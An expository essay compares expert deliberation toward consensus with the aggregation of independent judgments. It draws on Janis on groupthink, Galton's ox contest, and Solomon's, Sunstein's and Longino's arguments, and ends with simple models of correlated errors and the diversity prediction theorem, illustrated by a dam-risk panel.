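# Groupthink in expert deliberation versus the aggregation of independent judgments

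## Two ways for a group of experts to reach one judgment

Governments, courts and companies often want a single judgment, such as a probability or a recommendation, from several experts. The experts can meet and talk until they all accept the same position. This is called deliberation toward agreement. Or each expert can give a separate judgment, and someone can combine the answers by a fixed rule such as a mean, a median or a vote. This is called aggregation. Psychologists, philosophers and forecasters disagree about which procedure makes better use of what the experts know. Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in the early 1970s, is one way deliberation can go wrong.

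Suppose a water authority wants to know how likely an old dam is to fail within ten years, and appoints a panel of seven experts. All seven have read the design file, and going by the file the dam looks sound. One, a geologist, has also seen photographs of muddy water seeping out at the foot of the dam. Before anyone speaks, six of the experts would put the chance of failure at 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 10 percent, and the geologist would put it at 30 percent.

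The chair opens the meeting by saying that 3 percent sounds about right, and two others nod. The member at 10 percent suggests going a little higher. The geologist is new to the panel and unsure what the photographs prove, so she mentions some seepage but doesn't pursue it. After an hour the panel settles on 4 percent and everyone signs. The authority receives that figure with reasons all seven members can accept. It isn't told about the 30 percent estimate, and probably isn't told about the seepage either.

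In the second method, the same seven members each write down a figure and seal it in an envelope before any discussion, and a clerk combines the figures. The mean is 57 divided by 7, or about 8 percent. The median, the middle figure of the seven, is 4 percent, the same as the meeting produced. The authority can see that one member's figure is far from the rest, and ask why, only if the clerk hands over all seven. Either way, the other six members never see the geologist's photographs, which might have changed their minds. If she had passed the photographs round at a meeting, the group could have ended at 25 percent.

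Agreement on wording can also hide disagreement about probability. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office responsible, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account in which Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the phrase, and heard figures from 20 to 80 percent.

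### What Janis meant by groupthink

The journalist William H. Whyte Jr. coined the term "groupthink" in *Fortune* magazine in 1952 for conformity that people openly defend as right and good, according to Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Groupthink*. Janis arrived at the term separately, by analogy with George Orwell's "doublethink", while studying American foreign-policy disasters. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) reproduces the definition from Janis's 1972 book, which describes groupthink as the way people think when they are deeply involved in a cohesive in-group and their "strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action".

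Janis held that cohesion, the members' attachment to the group, is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Faults in how the group works make it likely: insulation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, a lack of methodical procedures, and members who share a background and ideology. Stress increases the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's or when recent failures have shaken their confidence.

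Janis also listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members of the group feel invulnerable and take its morality for granted. They explain away warnings and hold a crude picture of their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, censor themselves, and take silence for agreement. Some members become what Janis called "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group.

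Most of these appear in Janis's account, in *Groupthink*, of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by exiles that President Kennedy approved in 1961. According to Janis, the adviser Arthur Schlesinger put strong objections, the equivalent of the geologist's 30 percent, in a memorandum to Kennedy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, but said little in the meetings. At the crucial meeting, Kennedy asked members for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger, the one person there whom he knew to have serious misgivings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push his objections. Rusk knew that three officials outside the group also had objections, but he did not pass them on. Schlesinger later wrote of a "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". The consensus was not real, because Kennedy, Rusk and the defense secretary, Robert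 McNamara, held widely differing assumptions about the plan.

Janis chose such cases knowing how they had ended, so they illustrate groupthink well but are weak tests of his model. Aldag and Fuller reviewed two decades of research and concluded that the model lacks consistent empirical support. The definition remains useful as a description even if Janis was wrong about the causes.

Groupthink, as Janis used the term, is narrower than everyday use suggests. It does not include seven engineers agreeing on a figure near 3 percent after looking hard at the alternatives. Janis did not object to that kind of agreement, and he thought a group with clear roles and sound procedures could probably decide better than any member working alone.

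Plain conformity is also different from groupthink. An engineer who believes the risk is 30 percent but says 4 percent to keep a contract is knowingly avoiding a penalty. Janis reserved "groupthink" for members who have absorbed the group's norms so thoroughly that they unintentionally stop criticizing. He argued that as people feel more secure in a group, conformity should decrease because they have less to fear from speaking up, while groupthink should increase because they are more eager to avoid disunity. Schlesinger, Janis's best-known example of self-censorship, doesn't fit this distinction well. He knew what he thought and kept quiet, which looks much like deliberate conformity.

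Experts can also share an error. If the design file contains a wrong figure for the spillway, all seven engineers will go wrong whether they meet or not. Janis conceded that faulty intelligence accounted for much of the misjudgment of Castro's forces, but he blamed the group for the fact that no adviser questioned the CIA's planners about it. The distinction matters because sealed envelopes may protect a frightened or over-loyal member but can't correct a wrong figure in the file.

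Janis's remedies keep the meeting. He wanted leaders to hold back their preferences at the start, several groups to work on the same question under different leaders, outside experts to challenge the members, and a "second-chance" session for remaining doubts before the final choice. A more radical proposal is to do without the meeting, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a contest to guess the weight of an ox.

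### Galton's ox and Surowiecki's conditions

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, paid sixpence each to guess an ox's weight after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the best guesses. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, leaving 787. Some guesses came from butchers and farmers, others from people with no special knowledge. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

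Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that both numbers were slightly off. The median guess was 1,208 pounds and the true weight was 1,197. The mean guess was also 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight. Individual guesses were much less accurate. The middle half ran from 1,162 to 1,236 pounds, so a randomly chosen guess had about an even chance of missing by 35 pounds or more.

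An exact hit in one contest is partly luck. The accuracy also depends on how the guesses are combined, since the median of the same cards was 11 pounds off. Galton still preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

Galton thought it important that the judgments were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". A century later the journalist James Surowiecki turned that remark into something like a theory. Surowiecki (2004), in *The Wisdom of Crowds*, gives four conditions under which a crowd's judgment is likely to be accurate:

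- diversity of opinion, so that each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts
- independence, so that the people around them do not determine anyone's opinion
- decentralization, so that people can specialize and draw on local knowledge
- aggregation, some mechanism that turns private judgments into a collective one

According to Surowiecki, every guess contains information and error. In a large and varied enough group, some people err high and others low, so the errors cancel and the information remains. This works only if the errors do not all lean the same way and the guesses contain some information to begin with. In Surowiecki's example, if children had been asked to trade shares after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, averaging their guesses would not have helped them pick out the company at fault.

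The book also describes a case closer to expert work than guessing an ox's weight, the search for the *Scorpion*, an American submarine that vanished in the Atlantic in 1968. The naval officer John Craven wrote out several scenarios for its loss and assembled mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men, but did not let them confer. Each man bet bottles of whisky on how likely the scenarios were and on details such as the submarine's speed and angle as it sank. Craven then combined the answers with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to estimate where the wreck lay. His method improved on the sealed-envelope panel by asking about parts of the problem separately, so a salvage man could apply his knowledge where it was relevant.

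Surowiecki writes that group members gain from learning from one another, but that too much communication can make the group as a whole less intelligent. He objects to asking people to shift their positions until everyone is content. He thinks the best collective decisions are "the product of disagreement and contest, not consensus or ...".

### Independence, information and two kinds of belief

People misread independence more easily than the other conditions. Strictly, it means that the members' errors are not correlated, so knowing that one member guessed too low does not help you predict whether the next one did. Keeping people apart does not guarantee it. Seven engineers in seven cities who all rely on the same faulty flood table are not independent, even if they have never spoken. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, a survey of how groups come to know things,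 trace such failures to common causes, including common evidence, a common theoretical outlook and even the temperature of the room. Adding voters who look at the same limited evidence cannot make a majority more reliable than that evidence allows. Galton's crowd was probably not perfectly independent either, since he supposed that some competitors went by whatever information they could pick up.

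Private information is evidence or reasoning that only one or a few members hold, like the geologist's photographs. Shared information is what all or most members have before they talk, like the design file.

Two more terms separate what people conclude on their own from what they conclude after learning what others think. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own evidence, before adjusting for other people's views. From the file and the photographs alone, the geologist puts the chance at 30 percent. An all-things-considered belief also gives weight to what others think. Knowing that six competent colleagues are all at 10 percent or below, she might bet as if the chance were 15 percent. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the phrase "independent impression" in a discussion on the blog Overcoming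 Bias. Philosophers have a similar idea. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who accepts that the experts are probably right even though the opposite still seems true to them, and argues that this "inclination" can make inquiring groups more accurate.

Mixing up the two kinds of belief leads people to count their own opinion as someone else's. Suppose Ann's impression is 4 percent and Ben's is 20 percent, and each averages their own figure with whatever they hear. Ann speaks first, and Ben moves to 12. If Ben then reports 12, Ann moves to 8, but if he reports his original 20, she moves to 12. Ann's own impression makes up half the weight in Ben's 12, yet she treats the whole figure as his opinion. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) therefore recommends that people act on the all-things-considered figure but usually report the impression. Someone might say that their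 own impression of the probability is 0.8, and that it falls to 0.6 once they allow for their peers' views.

### The argument, and why AI risk makes it pressing

The argument against having experts meet is that deliberation toward agreement suppresses dissent and private information, and that aggregating independent judgments preserves both. The philosopher Miriam Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have each defended versions of this argument.

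Either claim can be wrong without the other being wrong. Discussion might bring out private information. Dietrich and Spiekermann list this among its possible benefits, along with weeding out bad reasons and putting new options on the agenda, but they also warn that groups tend to dwell on what was widely accepted beforehand. Whether aggregation preserves dissent depends on what is reported. A full list of sealed estimates preserves it, but a mean keeps only a trace and a median may keep none. In the dam case, the median would still have been 4 if the geologist had written 90 instead of 30, and no averaging rule would have preserved the photographs themselves.

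For many subjects, one could settle the matter by comparing judgments with outcomes. A butcher can weigh the ox. The elections and football games in Surowiecki's book produce results within months at most, so a forecaster who keeps getting them wrong finds out. The chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe is harder to check. Suppose one panel puts it at 5 percent over the next ten years and another at 50 percent. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the panels will have given that outcome probabilities of 95 and 50 percent, so it favors the lower estimate by less than two to one. A catastrophe would favor the higher estimate by ten to one, but the correction would come too late to be much use.

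There is also no obvious substitute for waiting. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are among the better tools for combining scattered judgments. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that these markets tend to work best when the event is near and well defined, when many participants hold independent evidence, and when little pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. A question about catastrophe from AI later this century is far off and hard to define, and many of the people who know most about it read one another's work. Some narrower questions about AI are resolved within a year or two, and forecasters can learn from those. On the larger questions, a government that hears 5 percent from one panel and 50 percent from another has to choose long before anyone can know which was closer, and it can judge the estimates by little except how each panel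 reached them.

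## The philosophical case against deliberation, and the replies

Philosophers of science have usually treated agreement among scientists as a mark of progress, and often of truth. Miriam Solomon (2001) replied in *Consensus in Science* that scientists have often made progress without agreeing, and that philosophers should work out what makes dissent good or bad. She offers an answer in her book *Social Empiricism*, from the same year. *Social Empiricism and Science Policy* (Rolin and Wray 2008) explains that answer in detail and then criticizes it.

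Solomon calls anything that moves a scientist toward one theory rather than another a "decision vector." Some decision vectors are empirical, such as striking data or a theory's success in predicting something new. Others have little to do with evidence, such as deference to authority, peer pressure, competition with rivals and a preference for simple theories. Philosophers often call these influences biases, but Solomon prefers a neutral term because their effects vary. For example, a desire for fame can make one scientist more careful and lead another to commit fraud.

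She therefore judges communities instead of individuals. An individual scientist need only work on a theory that has some empirical success, but the community has to divide its effort well among such theories. Suppose theory A explains most of the known results in a field, and theory B explains a few that A cannot. The evidence should then lead most scientists to work on A and some to work on B, in proportion to each theory's success, while other influences, such as ambition and deference, should on balance favor neither. If those influences all favor A, B gets less work than it deserves, even if no one has reasoned badly. Solomon thinks the field should unite behind A only when A has all the available empirical successes.

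The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, objects that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, including plate tectonics, Solomon's own model case. Oreskes adds that Solomon overlooks people who use dissent as a political tool, for example against the evidence linking tobacco to cancer. Solomon could answer that under her rule a theory with no empirical success deserves no share of research. But people who want to manufacture doubt can often find some real result that the accepted theory doesn't yet explain, so the rule gives only partial protection.

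Rolin and Wray object to the step from communities to individuals. Peer pressure and ambition sometimes spread research usefully, but that doesn't mean nobody should discourage them, since they can also mislead an entire field. Rolin and Wray also doubt that the officials who set science policy could identify such influences. A looser version of the theory avoids this practical problem. In *Norms of Epistemic Diversity*, Solomon calls diversity "a blunt epistemic tool" and says there are typically several adequate ways to diversify. A funder can follow that advice by funding more than one theory, without measuring anyone's ambition.

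### Solomon's argument against talking until everyone agrees

In a 2006 article, *Groupthink versus The Wisdom of Crowds*, Solomon turned from scientific fields to groups that meet and talk. Ritola, in *Deliberative Democracy, the Deliberating Agent, and Critical Thinking* (2015), describes her target as a traditional picture that she finds in Plato, John Stuart Mill, Karl Popper and the philosopher of science Helen Longino. In that picture, people who reason together do better than the same people would alone, because they test one another's arguments and bring hidden assumptions to light. Solomon's argument against it runs roughly as follows:

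1. Pressure to agree leads members of a group to drop or hide dissenting views.
2. Dissenters often hold data that the others lack, so the group loses the data along with the dissent.
3. A rule for combining separate judgments can use what each member knows without requiring the members to agree or to justify themselves to one another.
4. A group can therefore reach a more accurate answer by combining separate judgments than by talking until it agrees.

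Mill and others in the tradition also valued dissent, but for the criticism it provokes, which sharpens people's views and should eventually lead them to agree. According to Ritola, Solomon thinks dissent is valuable even if nobody discusses it, because it keeps information available.

The pressure will vary in strength from group to group. Solomon relied partly on Janis, whose model of groupthink has little consistent support, but her argument depends only on people holding back, for whatever reason, and they don't always do so. Ritola cites an experiment by Maija Setälä, Kimmo Grönlund and Kaisa Herne in which groups of citizens discussed nuclear power. Some groups ended with a secret ballot and others had to write a common statement, and the researchers found no systematic evidence of social pressure when they compared the two. The groups had rules of procedure, an impartial moderator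 and expert information, so the result may not apply to a panel whose chair opens by naming a figure.

The claim about data is true of the geologist on the dam panel, who has photographs that the others haven't seen. Other dissenters only have a different hunch or are mistaken, and the group loses less when they keep quiet.

The claim that a combining rule uses what each member knows is also slightly overstated. Without the geologist, the mean of the dam estimates is 4.5 percent, and her 30 percent raises it to about 8, so the photographs affect the answer although nobody else has seen them. But the size of the effect depends on how many people are on the panel. If she had 69 colleagues whose estimates also averaged 4.5 percent, she would raise the mean by less than half a percentage point, however alarming the photographs were.

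In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, Solomon grants that agreement among experts can be additional evidence for what they conclude. It is presumably better evidence if they reached the conclusion separately.

### Sunstein's four failures

Cass Sunstein, in *Group Judgments* (2005), makes a parallel case. He thinks group members keep information to themselves for two reasons. Some defer to what others have already said, taking it as evidence that they themselves are wrong. Others fear the disapproval of colleagues and bosses. He traces four failures to these pressures:

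- Discussion can amplify errors. When several members start with the same mistake, each hears it from the others and becomes surer of it.
- Members can fall into a cascade, in which later speakers follow earlier ones and ignore or withhold their own evidence.
- Groups dwell on the information that everyone has and neglect what only one member knows.
- Groups polarize, which means that members end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward.

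In the dam meeting, the members stay close to the chair's opening figure and pay little attention to the seepage. If the panel had also polarized, it might have settled on 1 or 2 percent, since nearly everyone already thought the dam was sound. Sunstein (2006) notes in *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)* that cascades can be reputational as well as informational. A member may follow the chair because the chair seems to know best, or just to stay on good terms.

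Polarization isn't always a mistake. According to Ritola, Sunstein accepts that people can reasonably become more confident when others reach the same conclusion from different premises. They go wrong if they treat agreement as new support when everyone started from the same evidence.

Sunstein also warns that discussion often narrows the spread of opinion and raises confidence without making the group more accurate. When the water authority receives a report with seven signatures under a figure of 4 percent, it can't tell how much of the agreement existed before the meeting, so it may treat the signatures as stronger evidence than they are.

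One of Sunstein's examples is the CIA's presumption that Iraq had active programs to make weapons of mass destruction. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the agency had shown several signs of groupthink. It had examined few alternatives and had not used its own procedures for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate. The example supports Sunstein's diagnosis better than it supports averaging, because if most of the analysts held the presumption, the average of their sealed estimates would have reflected it too. The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 fits his case better. Investigators found that NASA's hierarchy made it hard for minority and dissenting opinions to reach the top, and a poll of the engineers might have brought those opinions to senior managers. Both inquiries began after serious failures, so, like Janis's cases, they can't show how often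 similar organizations get things right.

Sunstein thinks the mean of separate estimates will often be more accurate than a discussion, and that prediction markets will often beat both. A trader can profit from private information, and the trade moves the price whether or not colleagues would have approved. He points out that such markets predicted the 2004 US presidential election very accurately and all eight major Oscar winners in 2005. These contests were easy for a market because many people knew something about them and the answers came soon. According to Ritola's summary of Sunstein, markets have done badly where there was little information to pool.

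Sunstein, however, writes that he hopes to "mend deliberative processes, not to end them". He would have members state their beliefs anonymously before they talk, assign them different roles, and ask them to improve the group's answer instead of trying to be right individually. His position is milder than the title *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets* suggests, and not far from Janis's.

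### A more accurate estimate or a wider search

Solomon defends dissent for different purposes in her book and her 2006 article. In the article she wants the group's answer to be more accurate now. In the book she wants scientists to pursue more than one theory, so that the field makes discoveries it would otherwise miss.

Averaging helps only with accuracy. The water authority can't learn from a figure of 8 percent that it should examine the foot of the dam. If it wanted a wider search, it would send the geologist back with a drill. This could be sensible even if all seven experts, including the geologist, thought the seepage was probably harmless, because drilling costs little compared with losing a dam. In Galton's contest, by contrast, nobody in Plymouth had any reason to keep pursuing the hypothesis that the ox weighed 1,400 pounds.

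If pressure to agree silences people, it harms both the group's accuracy and its search, since a silent member neither influences the estimate nor wins support for an unpopular line of research. Solomon's claim that dissenters often hold data that others lack is also relevant to both. Her claim that a combining rule can use what each member knows is relevant only to accuracy, and her claim that scientists should divide their effort in proportion to each theory's success is relevant only to the search. This last claim gives no reason to think that averaging members' judgments would be more accurate than holding a meeting, so a reader who accepts all of *Social Empiricism* can still reject the 2006 article.

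The two purposes can also conflict. A scientist who is stubbornly overconfident about a neglected theory may be useful to the field because she'll keep working on it when others would give up. But her estimate of the theory's chances would skew an average unless someone equally stubborn on the other side cancelled it out. Solomon's requirement that ambition and deference pull equally toward every successful theory would help such errors cancel. Solomon doesn't expect this balance to arise by itself, and she rejects the idea of an "invisible hand of reason".

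The distinction between impressions and all-things-considered beliefs eases the conflict somewhat. The stubborn scientist can choose her research by her own impression and, when asked for a probability, give the one she'd bet on after taking her colleagues' doubts into account.

### Longino on criticism

Solomon and Longino disagree about whether dissent must be voiced to be useful. Helen Longino (2021), in *What's Social about Social Epistemology?*, argues that scientists produce knowledge by criticizing one another, and that they need disagreement.

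Longino's argument starts from a gap between data and theories. Scientists observe chemical reactions and draw conclusions about molecules, or observe an organism's traits and draw conclusions about its genes. Which theory the observations support depends on background assumptions, so the same data can support different theories under different assumptions. Her example is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which used interference patterns in light to look for signs of the ether, the medium in which physicists then thought light traveled. Before relativity, physicists could take the patterns as support for the claim that objects contract as they move through the ether. Under relativity theory, physicists would expect the same patterns because there is no ether and light travels at a constant speed.

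When everyone in a group makes the same assumption, they are unlikely to notice it until someone who doesn't share it objects. Longino therefore makes criticism part of her definition of scientific knowledge. To count as knowledge, a claim must fit what it is about, and a community must have accepted it after criticism that meets certain norms.

Longino illustrates how her approach differs from averaging with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Two medical researchers have the same data but reach different conclusions, because one gives more weight to fitting the data closely and the other to simplicity. Christensen would have each of them allow for possible bias and move toward the other's conclusion. Longino would have them examine their assumptions and goals to find out what in the context favors one conclusion or the other. Averaging, like Christensen's advice, puts the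 group somewhere between the two researchers without revealing what they disagreed about.

Experts may also have to talk before they can estimate anything. In 2020 a weather station in Antarctica reported a record high temperature. Longino points out that climate scientists couldn't use the reading as an accepted observation until a panel of experts had reviewed and discussed it.

Solomon's best answer is that Longino defends criticism, which is different from deliberation toward agreement. Longino says that inquiry can end in continuing exchange, and that only certain contexts require even a temporary consensus. Solomon can therefore welcome criticism among scientists who argue in journals for years, with different employers and no common deadline, and still distrust a committee that has to sign a report by a fixed date. She can add that Longino's norms are ideals, as Longino accepts, whereas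 research on groupthink concerns how people behave in meetings.

This is a good answer to anyone who cites Longino in defense of consensus panels, but it doesn't show that dissent would be just as useful if nobody discussed it. If all seven experts have used the same faulty flood table, collecting their estimates in sealed envelopes won't fix the error, because someone has to ask where the table came from.

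### Research teams and scientific specialties

Deborah Tollefsen (2006), in *Group Deliberation, Social Cohesion, and Scientific Teamwork*, takes a position between Longino's optimism and Solomon's pessimism. She looks at small research teams and accepts that groups sometimes suppress dissent. But she draws on research on group dynamics for ways to reduce groupthink, and concludes that one can be "cautiously optimistic" about deliberation in certain scientific contexts.

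Her choice of research teams matters because much of their work doesn't produce separate estimates that could be averaged. Longino describes a physics experiment, first discussed by the philosopher John Hardwig, that measured a single property of a charm particle and whose paper had 99 authors. They included specialists in detectors, materials, statistics and theory, and none of them, including the leader, could check all the others' contributions. Each specialist supplied a piece that the others needed rather than a rival estimate of the result. Craven did combine specialists' separate answers in his search for the *Scorpion*, but only after he had worked out how the pieces of the problem fitted together.

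Solomon doesn't have to deny any of this. According to Ritola, she never thought groupthink was unavoidable, and said that groups need some structure to prevent it and that researchers should study which structures work. She can still ask Tollefsen to compare a well-run discussion with more than a badly run one. When the task is to estimate a number, the discussion should also beat the average of the estimates the same people would have written down beforehand, which is much easier to obtain.

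K. Brad Wray (2014), in *Collaborative Research, Deliberation, and Innovation*, thinks Solomon applied the research on groupthink to the wrong kind of group. Scientific specialties reach consensus without deliberating. The world's geologists, for example, did not all meet and talk until they accepted plate tectonics. Research teams do deliberate, and Wray thinks groupthink is a real danger when they need to come up with new ideas, so members should have time to work alone. He thinks a team is less prone to groupthink when evaluating and choosing among ideas, and that it then benefits from interaction among its members.

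Wray is right that a study of committees can't explain how an entire specialty comes to agree, but Solomon's 2001 theory doesn't depend on committees. Scientists who never meet can still defer to the same authorities and feel the same peer pressure, which can lead a field to abandon a promising theory. Some experts also do reach consensus in a meeting, as in the medical consensus conferences that Solomon discussed in a 2015 book. She acknowledged there that consensus is important in medicine, according to the conference abstract *Commentary from Miriam Solomon* (2022).

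Wray's claim that evaluation is the safer stage matters more for expert panels, because a panel that estimates a risk is evaluating something it has already been given. The Bay of Pigs is an awkward case for him, since Kennedy's advisers were evaluating an existing plan and Schlesinger mostly kept his objections to it out of the meetings. But Wray says only that groups are less prone to groupthink at this stage, and one case can't show otherwise. A team could follow his advice and still guard against the problem that worries Solomon if members wrote down their verdicts before discussing them.

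### Who has to justify the answer

Solomon also uses the failures of discussion to argue against internalism, the view that if a belief is justified, the person who holds it can find out why by reflection. According to Ritola, she thinks the traditional picture of discussion is internalist, because the participants improve their beliefs by reflecting together on reasons. Since discussion sometimes preserves errors or makes them worse, she concludes that internalism is false.

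Ritola replies that internalism doesn't imply that discussion works. A shy schoolboy remembers that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and remembers where he learned it, but can't get the words out when the teacher asks. An internalist can still say that the boy's belief is justified. Ritola thinks Solomon's evidence counts instead against the view that people are justified in a belief only if they can defend it in debate. If debates can go wrong, winning or losing one is an unreliable sign of who has good reasons.

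Solomon could give up her claim about internalism without losing much, because her argument that separate judgments can be more accurate doesn't depend on it. Ritola finds it undeniable that discussion isn't necessarily better than having the same people answer separately. Ritola also remarks that perception and memory sometimes fail too, yet nobody concludes that they can't justify beliefs. That is fair, but Solomon is comparing two methods, and a method can justify beliefs and still be the worse of the two.

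Decisions that bind the public raise a harder problem. Ritola holds that citizens have a right to reasons they can accept, so whoever makes the decision must be able to defend it. Rolin and Wray make a similar demand of scientists, drawing on the philosopher Michael Williams. Scientists don't have to give evidence for all their views in advance, but they have a duty to defend or revise a view if someone challenges it with an appropriate argument. A group can divide this duty among its members.

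Solomon's best reply would be that experts who don't have to persuade one another can still explain themselves to the public. Each envelope could contain a page of reasons along with the number, and the geologist could enclose the photographs. This answers much of Ritola's objection, provided that someone reads the reasons.

People can also come to trust a method that doesn't provide reasons. Ritola says they can be justified in believing a prediction market's forecasts once they have checked such markets against reality often enough. This works for elections, but nobody can build up such a record on questions that will stay open for decades, so readers have to depend much more on the reasons given.

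### What a combined answer leaves out

A page of reasons in every envelope doesn't tell the authority which reasons the group accepts, and a vote on them can make matters worse. Magnus (2011), in *The epistemology of inclusiveness (or) Particular epistemic communities are always a mess*, gives the example of three judges who each hold consistent views but whose majority votes are inconsistent. Three engineers could do the same:

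| | Is the seepage getting worse? | Would worsening seepage endanger the dam? | Is the dam in danger for this reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Third engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The engineers vote two to one to accept each of the two reasons for thinking the dam is in danger, but they also vote two to one to reject the conclusion. Solomon (2005), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, reports a general result by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. No rule for combining yes-or-no judgments can guarantee consistent results if it has to accept any consistent set of individual views, give a verdict on every proposition, treat all members alike and treat all propositions alike.

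Solomon knew about this result a year before she published her argument against deliberation, and it doesn't refute her. The authority can get a consistent answer by asking the engineers to vote only on the conclusion, or only on the two reasons. But here the first method gives "no" and the second gives "yes", and the votes give the authority no basis for choosing between the methods. In a discussion, the second engineer would have to explain why worsening seepage is harmless, and the third would have to explain why the seepage isn't worsening, which might show that one of them is wrong.

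Someone also has to choose the question. The water authority asked how likely the dam is to fail within ten years. The geologist may think it would be more useful to ask how much lowering the reservoir by two meters would reduce the risk, but she can't say so with a percentage. Prediction markets have the same limit, since traders can bet only on contracts that someone has written.

Richard Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, raises a more basic difficulty. A combining rule leaves people's opinions unchanged, and the members may accept the result only because they accept the method. But seeing one another's estimates gives them new evidence, which rational people take into account. The other six experts on the dam panel should wonder what the geologist knows. If they revise their estimates, the first average is out of date. The revisions can also be evidence. Suppose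 Ann knows that Bob is a good judge of whether Cara is reliable. If Bob moves toward Cara's estimate, Ann has a reason to move too. Bradley concludes that anyone combining rational people's judgments can't ignore what they would learn from each other.

Solomon can accept this kind of learning without returning to deliberation that aims at agreement. The experts could give their first estimates before seeing anyone else's, then exchange evidence and estimate again. None of them would have to accept the final average as their own opinion. Some defenders of deliberation have moved in the same direction. Peter (2016) writes in *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* that earlier theorists wanted public discussion to end in consensus, while contemporary ones allow disagreement to persist and leave room for a vote.

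## What formal models say about independence and discussion

How much the water authority gains from collecting seven sealed estimates depends on how correlated the experts' errors are and on how much each expert knows that the others don't. Simple mathematical models quantify both, at least for idealized experts who behave as the models assume.

### Why a hundred experts can be worth about three

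Suppose n experts each estimate the height of the worst flood a dam will face in a century. Each estimate is the true height plus an error. Over many such questions, the errors average zero and have variance (average squared size) s². Any two experts' errors have correlation r. If r is 0, one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if r is 1, all the experts make the same error.

To find the variance of the average estimate, start with the sum of the errors. Its variance contains n individual variances of s² each, plus a covariance of rs² for every ordered pair of different experts, of which there are n(n − 1). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so:

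variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

When the correlation r between experts' errors is 0, the variance of their average is s²/n, where s² is the variance of a single expert's error. Averaging a hundred experts then cuts the variance to a hundredth. When r is 0.3, averaging a hundred experts cuts it only to 0.307 of s², slightly better than three independent experts would do. If a single expert typically misses by a meter, the average of a hundred independent experts typically misses by 10 centimeters, and the average of the hundred correlated experts by 55.

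Adding more experts hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.3, seven experts are worth 2.5 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.26, and a million would be worth 3.33, which is almost exactly the limit of 1/r. Each error can be split into a part that all the experts share, with variance rs², and a part peculiar to each expert, and averaging shrinks only the peculiar part. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the problem more generally in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly when sources depend on one another.

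The formula assumes that the errors average to zero in the long run. If all the experts use a flood table that runs half a meter low, the expected squared error of their average is the variance above plus the square of the bias, 0.25. The bias term doesn't contain n, so adding experts doesn't reduce it. A hundred experts who were otherwise independent would still miss by about half a meter. Their average would hardly change if the authority hired a hundred more who used the same table, and the authority could easily mistake that stability for accuracy.

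Correlation also affects whom to hire. Suppose the authority has one engineer, whose errors have a variance of 1, and wants to add another. A colleague who is just as accurate, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the engineer's, brings the variance of their average down to 0.9. An outsider with a variance of 1.5 and uncorrelated errors brings it down to about 0.63, despite being less accurate than the colleague. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that crowds gain most when their members' judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent, so that when one person's estimate is too high, another's tends to be too low.

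Unequal weights could do better still if someone knew exactly how the experts' errors were related, but nobody knows a new panel's errors that well. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives a three-person example in which adding two people's estimates and subtracting the third person's removes the error completely.

Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that averaging a group's judgments is almost always better than relying on one member, even when the members are biased. They reanalyzed an experiment in which researchers had deliberately made people's predictions of sports results more biased. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still did better than its members. These findings don't show whether averaging is better than discussion, because a discussion might have removed the bias.

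### What disagreement adds to an average

An exact identity, often called the diversity prediction theorem, relates a group's error to its members' disagreements:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their own average

The last term is the group's diversity. The identity follows from splitting each member's error into two parts, the difference between the member's estimate and the group average and the difference between the group average and the truth, then squaring the errors and averaging them. The cross-terms disappear because differences above and below an average cancel.

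Suppose a thorough investigation later shows that the dam's chance of failure was 15 percent. The sealed estimates were 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 30 percent. Their average squared error is 133 and their diversity is 86, so the squared error of their average is 47, a miss of about 7 percentage points. In the meeting, all seven members ended up at 4 percent, which is 11 points too low. The discussion reduced the members' average squared error from 133 to 121, but it raised the panel's squared error from 47 to 121 because it eliminated the diversity in their estimates.

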